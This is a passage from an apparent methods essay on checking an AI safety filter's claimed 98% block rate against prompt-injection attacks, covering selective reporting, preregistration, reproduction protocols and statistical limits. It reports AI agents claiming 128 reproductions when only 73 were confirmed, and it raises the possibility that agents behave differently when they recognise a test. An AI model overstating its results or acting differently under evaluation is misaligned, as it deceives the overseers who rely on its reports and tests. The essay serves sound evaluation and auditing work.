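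The two sides disagree about how much a company gains by testing several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures. In the summary of the relevant section, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the researchers had drawn the simulated scores from a bell curve whose width they chose arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena is right about the simulation, because the size of the gain depends largely on the width of the curve.

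The researchers' experiment on the live site is harder to dismiss. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the two scores' margins of error overlap, as expected for identical models, but a company that may publish only the higher score still benefits from the difference. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of nearly 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. That estimate falls between the two sides' figures and would shrink with more votes.

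Arena also argued, in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that private variants can differ in quality and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. It added that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck on a model's score. Both points are fair, and fresh votes correct for luck as the filter's 500 new prompts do. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of a model tested anonymously before release is "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

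Companies may still test several variants privately, and only they see the results. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and limit how many variants a company could test at once. The blogger Simon Willison objected that hiding the other scores deprives the public of a useful signal about how good a company is at building models, and fresh votes don't solve that problem. The filter's buyers would lose a similar signal. If the other nine configurations blocked only 80% of attacks, a buyer should worry that a small change in settings could ruin the filter, even if the winning configuration did well on new prompts.

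Small gaps between models can be a bigger problem for a ranking than hidden variants. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims from a different leaderboard that one model beats the one ranked just below it. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to support the claim even if the company had tested only one version.

### Accounting for every run

For the filter, the reviewer can build a list of runs in four steps. Publishing the code wouldn't replace any of these steps, because the code reproduces the winning configuration but not the search that led to it.

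The first step is to ask for a list of test runs compiled from logs and bills, because people forget failed runs and tend to remember a long afternoon of adjustments as one attempt. Useful records include invoices from cloud providers, the code's version history, and the folders where test scripts save their output. For example, testing ten configurations of a filter on 1,500 prompts each should take 15,000 calls to the filter. If the filter runs on a paid service and the bill shows 18,000 calls, the developer needs to explain the other 3,000, which would be enough to test two more configurations. The explanation may be innocent, such as debugging. This step catches forgotten runs and careless omissions, but it won't catch tests run on a personal account or on the developer's own hardware.

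Next, the reviewer compares the tests the developer planned with those it reported. The plan may be in a funding application, a project tracker or an old email. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful omissions in AI models' medical answers, includes this comparison in a table of each registered test, the test actually run, and any difference. For one hypothesis, the researchers had planned to exclude empty answers but instead gave GPT-5.2's empty answers the worst score. The table shows that under the original plan, five of six models meet the criterion and GPT-5.2 does not. Comparing plans with results reveals dropped test sets and switched outcomes, unless the developer wrote or edited the plan after seeing the results.

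For every prompt removed from the test, the reviewer asks who removed it, why, and whether that person already knew the result. If the developer had started with 520 attack prompts and removed 20, the reviewer could count all 20 as misses, which would reduce the block rate from 98% to 94.2%. If the claim still holds in this worst case, the reasons for the exclusions hardly matter. Otherwise, someone independent should read the 20 prompts.

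Anthropic had a similar gap when it used an AI model to scan its training environments for rewards that might encourage power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check of those environments and found them no more worrying than the rest, which removed much of METR's uncertainty. The reviewer should ask for the number of failures even when a developer says a scan covered everything. This step catches items that left some trace, but a developer could still hide the 20 prompts by deleting them from every copy of the file.

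Finally, the person who ran the tests expands the signed list of configurations, which the terms already require, into a statement of completeness. For the filter, it could read:

> We tested ten configurations. The attached list covers every test we started, including those that crashed or that we stopped, and every prompt we removed, with the reason. We know of no other result that would weaken the announcement.

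Signing a statement that the reported negative results are complete makes people check their records. If an omitted result is discovered later, they have made a false statement rather than just an embarrassing oversight. A reviewer can't tell from the statement whether someone is lying, but has a better chance of finding out by asking an engineer, separately and before the statement arrives, what the team tried that didn't work.

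A determined developer could defeat all four steps by secretly running the bad tests elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, even for auditors with deep access to a company. The filter's reviewer should therefore write that the records agree with the developer's list, without suggesting that the list is certainly complete.

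### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration makes much of this checking easier. Before testing begins, the developer records what it will test and how it will judge the results, and gives the record to someone else. The reviewer can then compare the reported results with this record, which is like the FDA's list but smaller.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether irrelevant numbers in a question sway AI models as they do people. Vaccaro ran the experiment in 2,430 ways by varying the model, the prompt and other choices. The results ranged from a strong effect in the same direction as in people to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher without a preregistered plan could have reported almost any conclusion.

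Some economists argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes an undisclosed search more likely, which seems right for a filter that a developer can retest quickly. Researchers could cheat by trying many options first and then preregistering the one that worked best. Vaccaro's template therefore asks them how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and has them confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie on the form.

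Journals in some other fields offer a format called registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and agree to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. In *Registered reports*, an analysis of early examples, 8.4% of the statistical tests in the registered studies were significant, compared with 28.4% in unregistered papers. Researchers may prefer this format for ideas they doubt, which may explain part of these gaps.

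Preregistration without a promise to publish has a weaker record. Contrary to its hypothesis, *Preregistration in practice* did not find that preregistered psychology studies reported fewer positive results than similar studies without a plan. This is probably because researchers can put a plan in a public archive and still abandon a disappointing study. The filter's developer should therefore agree in the contract to publish the results of the planned test, even if they are bad.

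Several AI evaluations in 2026 used some form of preregistration. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and scoring scripts before collecting any data. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system that generates personalised content, limited the number of changes to the system, kept every failed attempt, and ruled out presenting a test set as fresh evidence once the researchers had seen it.

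The date of a plan needs independent proof. For *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the researchers froze their plan in a private repository and published the plan's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A reader can use the hash to check a copy of the plan, but the researchers acknowledge that no outsider recorded when they froze it. The filter's developer could create such a record in a minute by emailing the hash to the reviewer before the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, includes a question about whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

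The strongest protection is to plan a test on something that doesn't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers who use an AI model to analyse data commit to their method and then run it on the next suitable model released. When some combination of prompt and settings had produced a false finding, the finding disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on another. In their own preregistered trial, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

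Much of this success may have come from screening out luck. On the task with 44 cases, the true answer was 50%, and any result of 53% or higher counted as a false finding. Most models judged 100 items, and a fair coin gives fewer than 53 heads in 100 tosses about 69% of the time, so a success rate of 73% is close to what chance would give. The protocol is still useful because reviewers want to remove lucky findings. After the developer freezes the filter's configuration, someone else could write the new attack prompts.

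### Judging redactions

In its March 2026 review, METR judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report by four criteria:

- Scope. What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification. Does the stated reason fit the material?
- Balance. Is the company's interest in secrecy reasonable when set against the public's interest in knowing?
- Materiality. Does the missing text bear on any of the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

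METR found the five redactions broadly reasonable. It thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that "public safety" was an incomplete label for another, which also concerned operational security. For the filter, it matters most whether a redaction hides material information. If the developer redacts the wording of an attack prompt, readers should still be able to see whether the filter missed it.

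These criteria work only for gaps that the developer has marked. METR did not review whether the extra information it received privately should have been in the report. The reviewer of the filter should ask for a list of results that the developer left out of the draft altogether, because readers can't notice those omissions as they would a black bar.

### If the list may still be incomplete

The reviewer can also ask how many unreported attempts there could have been before the evidence no longer supported the claim. Yang and Chen take this approach to leaderboards because outsiders never learn how many variants a company tested. The same reasoning works for the filter.

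A configuration that truly blocks 96% of attacks would score 490 or better in about one test in 100. If the developer tried ten such configurations with independent errors, the chance of at least one scoring that high would be about 9%. The claim "blocks more than 96% of attacks like these" would meet the usual 5% standard if the developer had tried five configurations, but not if it had tried ten. The claim "blocks more than 95%" would still meet the standard after more than 100 attempts. If the configurations tend to miss the same prompts, both claims can meet it after even more attempts.

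The developer could therefore report a headline figure a few points lower that depends much less on anyone's word about the number ten. That figure wouldn't protect against deleted prompts, a dropped test set or a filter tuned to the test, so the reviewer would still need the logs and a fresh set of prompts.

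## Reproducing the results without the author's help

A log can match an announcement when both contain the same error. To check whether the filter blocks 490 of 500 attack prompts, the reviewer, or someone the reviewer appoints, should try to get the result independently. They can do a rerun, which repeats the test with the developer's code and data, or a rebuild, which recreates the test from the written description without the developer's code.

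### What reruns and rebuilds can show

A successful rerun shows that the developer's files are complete and produce the published number, but it can't show that the number means what the announcement implies, because it repeats any mistakes in the files. For example, if the scoring script counts a crash as a block, the reviewer's rerun will too.

A test may also overstate how well a tool works, even when its result can be reproduced. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) retested fifteen detectors that screen AI agents' inputs for hidden instructions. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the attacks in a benchmark called BIPIA but only 2.1% in another, AgentDojo, which uses the kind of tool outputs that agents work with. In both cases the detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Anyone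 who reran the BIPIA test would get 95.1% again and could correctly report that they had reproduced the result.

Liu found the overlap by searching PIGuard's published training data for the opening characters of each BIPIA attack and document. If the developer provides the filter's training data, a reviewer could search it for the 500 test prompts in the same way. Finding no matches would be only weak evidence that the filter wasn't trained on the prompts, because the search misses reworded copies. Liu also found that the format of the training inputs mattered more than whether a detector had seen particular attacks.

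Scoring rules can matter just as much. In a small experiment in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text. Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's text was the same. A rerun uses the author's rule, but someone rebuilding the test would have to write the rule from the description and would probably discover how much the score depended on it.

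A successful rebuild shows more than a successful rerun, but a failed one is harder to interpret. The description may omit a step, the person rebuilding may have made a mistake, or the original result may be wrong. It makes sense to start with the rerun, which usually takes less work and has fewer ways to fail.

The two can also disagree because the code doesn't do what the paper describes. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used AI agents to compare 100 papers with any code released for them. Of these, 87 had released code, and the agents found a median of seven discrepancies per paper. Most were missing code or differences between the paper and the code. The agents found the code behind every result they traced in only 8 of the 100 papers.

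An outsider checking the filter needs to rebuild only the test, since buyers will use the developer's version of the filter. The outsider would write new attack prompts from the developer's description of the old ones, run the developer's filter on them, and score the results with a new script.

### A protocol for the attempt

The reviewer and the developer should agree on the following rules before the attempt starts:

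1. Use a clean machine that has never held the developer's files. A missing software library will then cause an error, as it would for any reader.
2. Use only the public package. For the filter, this means the exact version, its settings, both sets of prompts, the scoring script and the instructions.
3. Write down the target number and the tolerance before running anything.
4. Set a time limit, such as two working days. If time runs out, the reviewer reports that the result wasn't reproduced within that limit.
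5. Log every obstacle, with the command, the error and whatever fixed it.
6. Ask the developer nothing in private. If an answer proves necessary, the developer adds it to the public instructions and the attempt starts again on a clean machine.

The public repository for *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a filter study, is one example of a suitable package. It fixes the exact version of the code, records which version of each dataset was loaded, and includes a log of every run's time and verdict.

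The last rule is there because a short email could save the reviewer an afternoon but would leave every later reader stuck at the same place. Restarting also tests whether the developer's new instruction works. Ideally, a different person makes the second attempt, because the first person already knows the answer. A fresh session with an AI agent is an easy substitute.

Reviewers can also bias a reproduction toward the published value. A reviewer may look for a mistake after getting 484 but will probably stop after getting 490. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *ReproBridge*, where they asked people to reproduce published results. The reproducers had to settle any unspecified choices before seeing a score, and could not repeat a valid run to get closer to the published value. They recorded diagnostic runs separately and gave reasons for replacing any result.

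If the full test is too expensive, the reviewer may run a smaller one and say so. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for a public reproduction challenge, tells participants to label such attempts "toy", to explain what prevented a full one, and not to present them as full reproductions.

### Raff's 255 papers

The best-known evidence on reproducing results without looking at the authors' code comes from a single researcher. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports Raff's attempts between 2012 and 2017 to implement 255 machine-learning papers dating from 1984 to 2017. In 162 cases (63.5%), Raff's code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims or met one of the alternative criteria.

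Raff tried to reproduce the results of 50 papers and wrote to their authors. The attempt succeeded for 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but for only 1 of the 24 where nobody replied. No other feature in the study predicted an individual outcome as well.

Some replies probably supplied a missing detail, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated the reproducer to keep trying. But authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers, so the replies may not explain all of the successes. The 50 papers were probably harder than average, because people rarely write to an author when everything works. Raff's figures imply success on 23 of those 50 papers (46%) and on 139 of the other 205 (68%). To measure the effect of replies, somebody would have to decide at random which questions to answer.

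Even if the replies did cause the successes, this would support the rule against private questions. If someone can reproduce a paper's results only after talking to its author, the paper leaves out information they needed, and the next reader who asks for it may not get a reply.

In Raff's study, success at reproducing papers did not differ significantly by whether authors had released their code. Raff deliberately avoided reading released code, so the study didn't test whether using it helps. Raff reproduced every paper that took only one reading, but this measure is partly circular because Raff counted the readings it took to produce an implementation. One person did all the work, and many of the papers described well-known algorithms with lecture notes available elsewhere, so someone else's success rate could be very different.

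Raff's longest successful reproduction took four and a half years, off and on. A reviewer with a two-day limit would have recorded a failure, so a verdict should state the time limit.

### What AI agents can reproduce

AI agents now make it practical to try to reproduce hundreds of papers. In RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers set one target result, a tolerance and a limit on computing time beforehand. They chose the experiment that needed the least computing time but would still establish the paper's main claim.

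The best agent's success rate was lower when authors had released less:

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run it | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run it | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

The authors chose what to release, so the groups of papers may differ in other ways too. For the best agent overall, the gap between the first and last groups is larger than chance would easily explain, but the gap between the first two isn't.

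The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. In 63, it rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's figures. It ran the wrong experiment in 46 and measured the wrong released file, such as a different model, in 38. For seven papers, a file the authors released gave a different setting from the paper. The filter's developer has ten configurations, so the package should state which one produced the 490.

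The agents were also poor judges of their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but an audit of their logs confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 and had only 10 confirmed, while the strongest agent claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. A statement that "an outside AI agent reproduced our result" therefore needs to be supported by the agent's log.

RECLAIM's rates are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do. RECLAIM tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and each agent tried each paper only once. No human tried to reproduce the results for comparison, so some of the 76 near misses may reflect ordinary variation between runs or errors in the papers.

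Wang and colleagues tested three Claude models and one Gemini model and reported much higher rates, mainly because the tasks were different. They started with 1,463 published results from 36 papers and had five people try to reproduce each one with AI assistance. They matched the published figure for 70.3% of the results and got a different figure for 12.5%. Missing files, broken software or faulty code blocked 12.7%, and limits on computing or access ruled out the rest. The AI models then attempted only the 1,029 results that people had matched, and reproduced 76.4% of them working from the authors' original code.

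An AI agent worked through each paper and improved its package by saving what it had needed to figure out: repaired code, a software setup, a script to launch each experiment and a guide explaining its choices. New sessions that received the improved packages succeeded on 92.6% of the results. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 percentage points, and the average cost fell by about a fifth. This supports putting every necessary answer into the public instructions. However, if the developer has to repair the filter's code in the process, they need to test it again and describe the repaired version in the announcement.

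### When two attempts disagree

A single failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it. The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge invited people to have their AI agents try to reproduce the conference's papers. It ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge found that at least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers and that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

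Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A forum reply to ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, explains how this could happen without either team making an obvious mistake. One team tested a mathematical claim at the exact endpoint of its range and found that it failed. Another team tested points inside the range, treated a miss near the endpoint as slow convergence, and got a "verified" verdict. The judge assessed each logbook on the evidence in it, so its verdict was about the team's attempt rather than the paper.

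Salunkhe and colleagues note that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, and some turned out to be wrong. Others exposed real problems, including a flawed theorem and a program that used a different formula from the one in its paper. The filter's reviewer should likewise give the developer the log of a failed attempt and ask for an explanation before calling the claim false. The developer may answer publicly, and the reviewer can then test the answer.

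The cost of trying to reproduce a paper varies widely. RECLAIM's attempts cost about $12 each on average, but it excluded papers that needed a lot of computing. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, an organisation called SAI spent a median of about $8,900 per paper trying to reproduce those that ICML had selected for its most prestigious talks. SAI completed 105 attempts and reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. The filter's test has 1,500 prompts and should cost very little to repeat, so the developer can't reasonably object to the expense.

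### Badges and journal checks

Computer-science conferences already run such checks and report the outcome on the published paper. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the largest association of computer scientists, recommends three kinds of badge. One shows that the authors have made their materials available, another that reviewers found the materials usable, and the third that somebody else obtained the main results. Sysartifacts' *Available Badges* explains that for the "Results Reproduced" badge, committee members use the authors' materials on the same or a comparable setup, and their results must match the paper's within an allowed tolerance. Because the committee reruns the authors' code, the badge doesn't rule out an error in that code.

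In May 2020 ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" on its badges (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so a badge's meaning depends on its date. "Reproduced" now means that others used the authors' materials, and "replicated" means that they developed their own. The filter's announcement should avoid both words and say "an outsider reran our test" or "an outsider rebuilt our test".

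Reviewers can't reproduce every result. According to cTuning's instructions for one conference, some experiments, such as training a large model, take weeks or months to rerun, so not every set of materials can earn the badge. Authors usually provide a small sample so reviewers can check at least part of the work.

CODECHECK, which Daniel Nüst and Stephen Eglen described in 2021, is a lighter scheme for scientific papers. A checker runs the authors' code and issues a certificate listing the results the code produced. Checkers note problems but don't investigate or fix them, and they don't judge whether the method is sound. They may talk to the authors, so a certificate provides weaker evidence than the protocol above that a stranger could reproduce the results without help. But it is also easier to obtain, and a developer with a broken package gets help sooner.

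Some journals publish a paper only after someone other than the author has rerun its analysis. In 2015 the *American Journal of Political Science* began sending the data and code for accepted papers to an outside archive, whose staff ran the analysis and compared the output with the article. If they found a problem, the authors had to correct the files and resubmit them. The American Economic Association has a data editor whose team makes similar checks before its journals publish a paper.

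Reproductions of other people's work have also become easier to publish. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) is an official track at this year's NeurIPS and has accepted 16 papers. That may attract more people to reproducing results, though few will choose a small company's filter unless asked.

### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance that suits one result can be useless for another. As a last resort, Raff accepted a number within 10% of the published one. The filter caught 490 of 500 attacks, and 10% below 490 is 441, so a rerun that missed 59 attacks would count as reproducing a test that missed 10.

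Wang and colleagues based their tolerance on how much the result varied between runs. They took the average of five human reproductions and allowed a margin of about three standard deviations on either side, or 1% of the average if that was larger. Both the published figure and the result of a later attempt had to fall within this range. An unexpectedly good score could fail too, which is sensible because it may mean that someone ran a different experiment.

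Suppose five runs of the filter on the same 500 prompts blocked 489, 490, 490, 490 and 491. Three standard deviations would be about two prompts, so the 1% minimum would apply and the range would be 486 to 494 blocks. That range allows 6 to 14 missed attacks. Because missed attacks harm the buyer, the reviewer should set the filter's tolerance by the number of missed attacks.

Many filters always give the same result for the same prompt. A rerun of such a filter should block the same 490 prompts and miss the same 10. The reviewer might allow a difference of one or two prompts if the machines do arithmetic slightly differently, but only for prompts that scored very close to the blocking threshold. If the filter relies on a model whose output is partly random, five runs will show how much variation to expect.

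### An outsider blocks 480 of 500

Using new prompts also introduces sampling variation. Suppose an outsider rebuilds the filter's test with 500 new attack prompts, and the filter blocks 480 of them, or 96% instead of 98%. The standard error of that 2-percentage-point difference is √(0.98 × 0.02 ÷ 500 + 0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 500), or about 1.08 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about -0.1 to 4.1 points.

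The new result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the old measurement. The filter might do equally well on both kinds of prompt, or it might do four points worse on the new ones. A drop of this size would also be unsurprising after the developer picked the best of ten configurations. Reporting that "an independent test found no significant difference" would be accurate but misleading, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

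The headline is harder to defend because it presents 98% as the filter's general block rate rather than as one measurement. Taken alone, the new result of 480 blocked out of 500 has a 95% confidence interval of about 93.9% to 97.4%, which doesn't include 98%. If the new prompts are a fair sample of the attacks the announcement refers to, the developer should stop using 98% as a general figure. The new result is also the better estimate because nobody selected it.

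More prompts would help, but only to a degree, because the original test was small. If the true rates are 98% and 96%, the outsider would need about 3,300 new prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference when compared against the developer's 500. Two new tests of equal size would need about 1,140 prompts each for the same chance. Publishing the result on the new prompts, without the comparison, would usually be more useful.

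The outsider should also run new ordinary prompts through the filter, with the same settings, to measure false alarms.

### Comparing results item by item

When both tests use the same prompts, the reviewer should compare the results for each prompt as well as the totals. Suppose the rerun on the original 500 prompts also blocks 480, missing the same ten and ten more. Ten results have changed, all for the worse. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all ten going the same way would be about 0.2%. The totals are the same as in the test on new prompts, but here the changes in individual results are strong evidence that the filter or its settings have changed.

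Equal totals can hide differences between runs. A rerun could block 490 prompts, as the original run did, but miss ten different ones. The announcement would look confirmed, although the two runs disagreed on 20 prompts.

Singh shows how common this is with compressed language models, smaller versions that developers often describe as equivalent to the originals. In 1,707 comparisons, the typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical difference in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

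Outsiders usually can't make this check. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none of the sources released item-by-item results for the tests behind its claim, though three released them for other tests. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The sample is small and doesn't cover safety tools, but the developer of a safety filter might easily make the same kind of claim, such as "the new version is twice as fast and just as safe".

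To support such a claim, Singh wants the developer to declare a margin beforehand and test enough items to show that the difference lies within it. If *d* is the share of items on which the two versions disagree and *m* is the margin, the number of items needed is roughly:

((1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* ÷ *m*)²

If two versions of the filter disagreed on 2% of attack prompts, the developer would need about 310 prompts to show that their block rates were within 2 percentage points, and about 1,240 to show that they were within 1 point. These sample sizes give a test at the usual 5% level an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the versions really are equally good. The existing 500 prompts would be enough only for the 2-point claim.

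The developer can release item-by-item results without revealing dangerous prompts. A file listing each prompt's identifier, the filter's score and whether the filter blocked the prompt would be enough for the comparison. Anyone rerunning the test would still need access to the prompts.

Published AI evaluations often omit basic settings needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* surveyed more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one such setting, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether such a gap comes from a different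 setup or an error.

### When the evidence can't be public

The protocol assumes a public package, but the filter's 500 attack prompts might help attackers, and other tests contain private data. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure. The less outsiders can check, the weaker the claim has to be:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
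| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts or a safe substitute, code, scoring rules, version and instructions | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers, plus a public summary and reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | A public explanation of the claim and the restriction | Context or description only |

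A restricted claim can't be used to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or that a release is justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues would not accept a paper as an empirical safety paper if its main result depends on a restricted claim.

The filter fits the controlled tier. The reviewer would follow the protocol with the private package, and the developer would publish the method, the settings and the item-by-item results. The developer could also publish a hash of the prompt file so that a second reviewer could later confirm they had received the same prompts. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer about the prompts, so the announcement should say that the check was confidential. If the developer refused to show the prompts to anyone, it could mention its internal test but could not use that test to support "ready for production".

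Authors could abuse the tiers by calling harmless material dangerous. Under the proposal, ordinary reviewers check whether the chosen tier suits the claim, and the confidential panel can move material to the public tier. If authors refuse a change of tier, their claim would be treated as weaker.

Confidential review can also expose the reviewer's material. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that outsiders who test a company's model through its online service usually reveal their prompts to the company. It describes an August 2026 report by Andrew Trask of the organisation OpenMined and others on "double blind" evaluation, which aims to keep both the prompts and the model confidential. They tried it on one of Google's smaller models. It would be simpler for the outsider testing the filter to run it on their own machine. If the developer offers the filter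 only as an online service, the outsider should assume that the developer has seen the new prompts and write others for any later test.

One objection to the tiers is that some safety tests are too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that the controlled tier doesn't require publication, and that medical ethics boards and people who handle software vulnerabilities already review sensitive material in confidence. This reply works for the filter but less well for the most dangerous tests, because a developer who runs a realistic test that nobody else may see can claim less than one who runs a milder public test. That could push developers towards the milder test. The rule is still defensible, since readers can't tell a realistic secret test from a bad one.

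Critics also argue that companies don't need a conference's approval and would publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim if it can't meet even the controlled tier. The first point is weak for product announcements, since few buyers will ask whether one passed peer review. The filter therefore has to rely on the contract with the reviewer to put pressure on companies.

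Reviewers could also leak the material or become too close to the companies. The proposal relies on recusal rules and on logs of who opened which files. The logs may deter a leak and help trace it, but they can't undo it. For the filter, the safest arrangement is probably for one reviewer to run the test on a wiped machine at the developer's premises and leave without a copy of the prompts.

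## What cannot be certified without production evidence

If the reviewer reruns the filter's test, gets the same 490 blocks, and finds that the rewritten announcement reports them fairly, the reviewer can certify that the filter blocked 490 of 500 test prompts. A buyer wants to know how many attacks will get through next year and how often the filter will interrupt ordinary work. The reviewer cannot certify an answer to either question without production evidence, which the developer does not have.

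A sound test can mislead about real use for several reasons. Some failures are too rare to show up in a test, and attacks may be much rarer in use than among test prompts. Inputs and settings change, people find ways around the tool, and AI agents may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### No failures in 300 sessions

The claim that the filter "has never let an agent cause harm" rests on 300 test sessions without a harmful action. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result:

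1. If agents cause harm in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that one session passes without harm is 1 − *p*.
2. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all *n* pass without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

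If a filter has no failures in a test of 300 sessions, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. A customer who runs 10,000 sessions a month could therefore see harm in about 100 of them without contradicting the test, though the true rate could also be zero. The 95% means that a filter with a failure rate above 1% would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the rate is below 1%.

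Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded *BMJ* readers of the 3 ÷ *n* rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean trials, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes nearly 30,000. The filter's 300 sessions barely meet the lowest requirement. If agents caused harm in one session in 1,000, a test of 300 sessions would still come out clean 74% of the time.

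Clean tests can still have value under Kaur's argument. A run of 300 clean sessions is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but weaker evidence against lower rates. If the developer says that an update cut harmful sessions from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, a clean run of 300 hardly supports the claim, because it is only 1.16 times as likely at the lower rate.

The reviewer also needs to know how the developer constructed the sessions, because sessions that share a script provide less evidence than independent ones. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sessions per script and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 30 scripts, ten sessions each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 sessions are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%. If sessions with the same script always ended the same way,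 only 30 would count and the limit would be about 10%. The reviewer also needs to know how many sessions contained an attack. If only 60 did, the limit on the rate of harm in those sessions is about 5%.

A run can show no failures for reasons other than the system being reliable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor needs additional evidence to rule out these reasons before relying on a lack of failures. For the filter, the scoring may have missed a harmful action. The reviewer can check the scoring by planting a few harmful actions in copies of the session logs and scoring them again.

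### Very rare failures

Some systems have to fail so rarely that no feasible test could show it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

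*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, has only an even chance of running for another billion without failure. The same holds for any other length of time. For the filter, 300 clean sessions give an even chance that the next 300 will be clean and about a 3% chance that the next 10,000 will be.

Someone with good reasons for confidence could start from a more favourable belief. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in a developer's track record, the design of the software and mathematical proofs of its properties. They found these help, but not nearly enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

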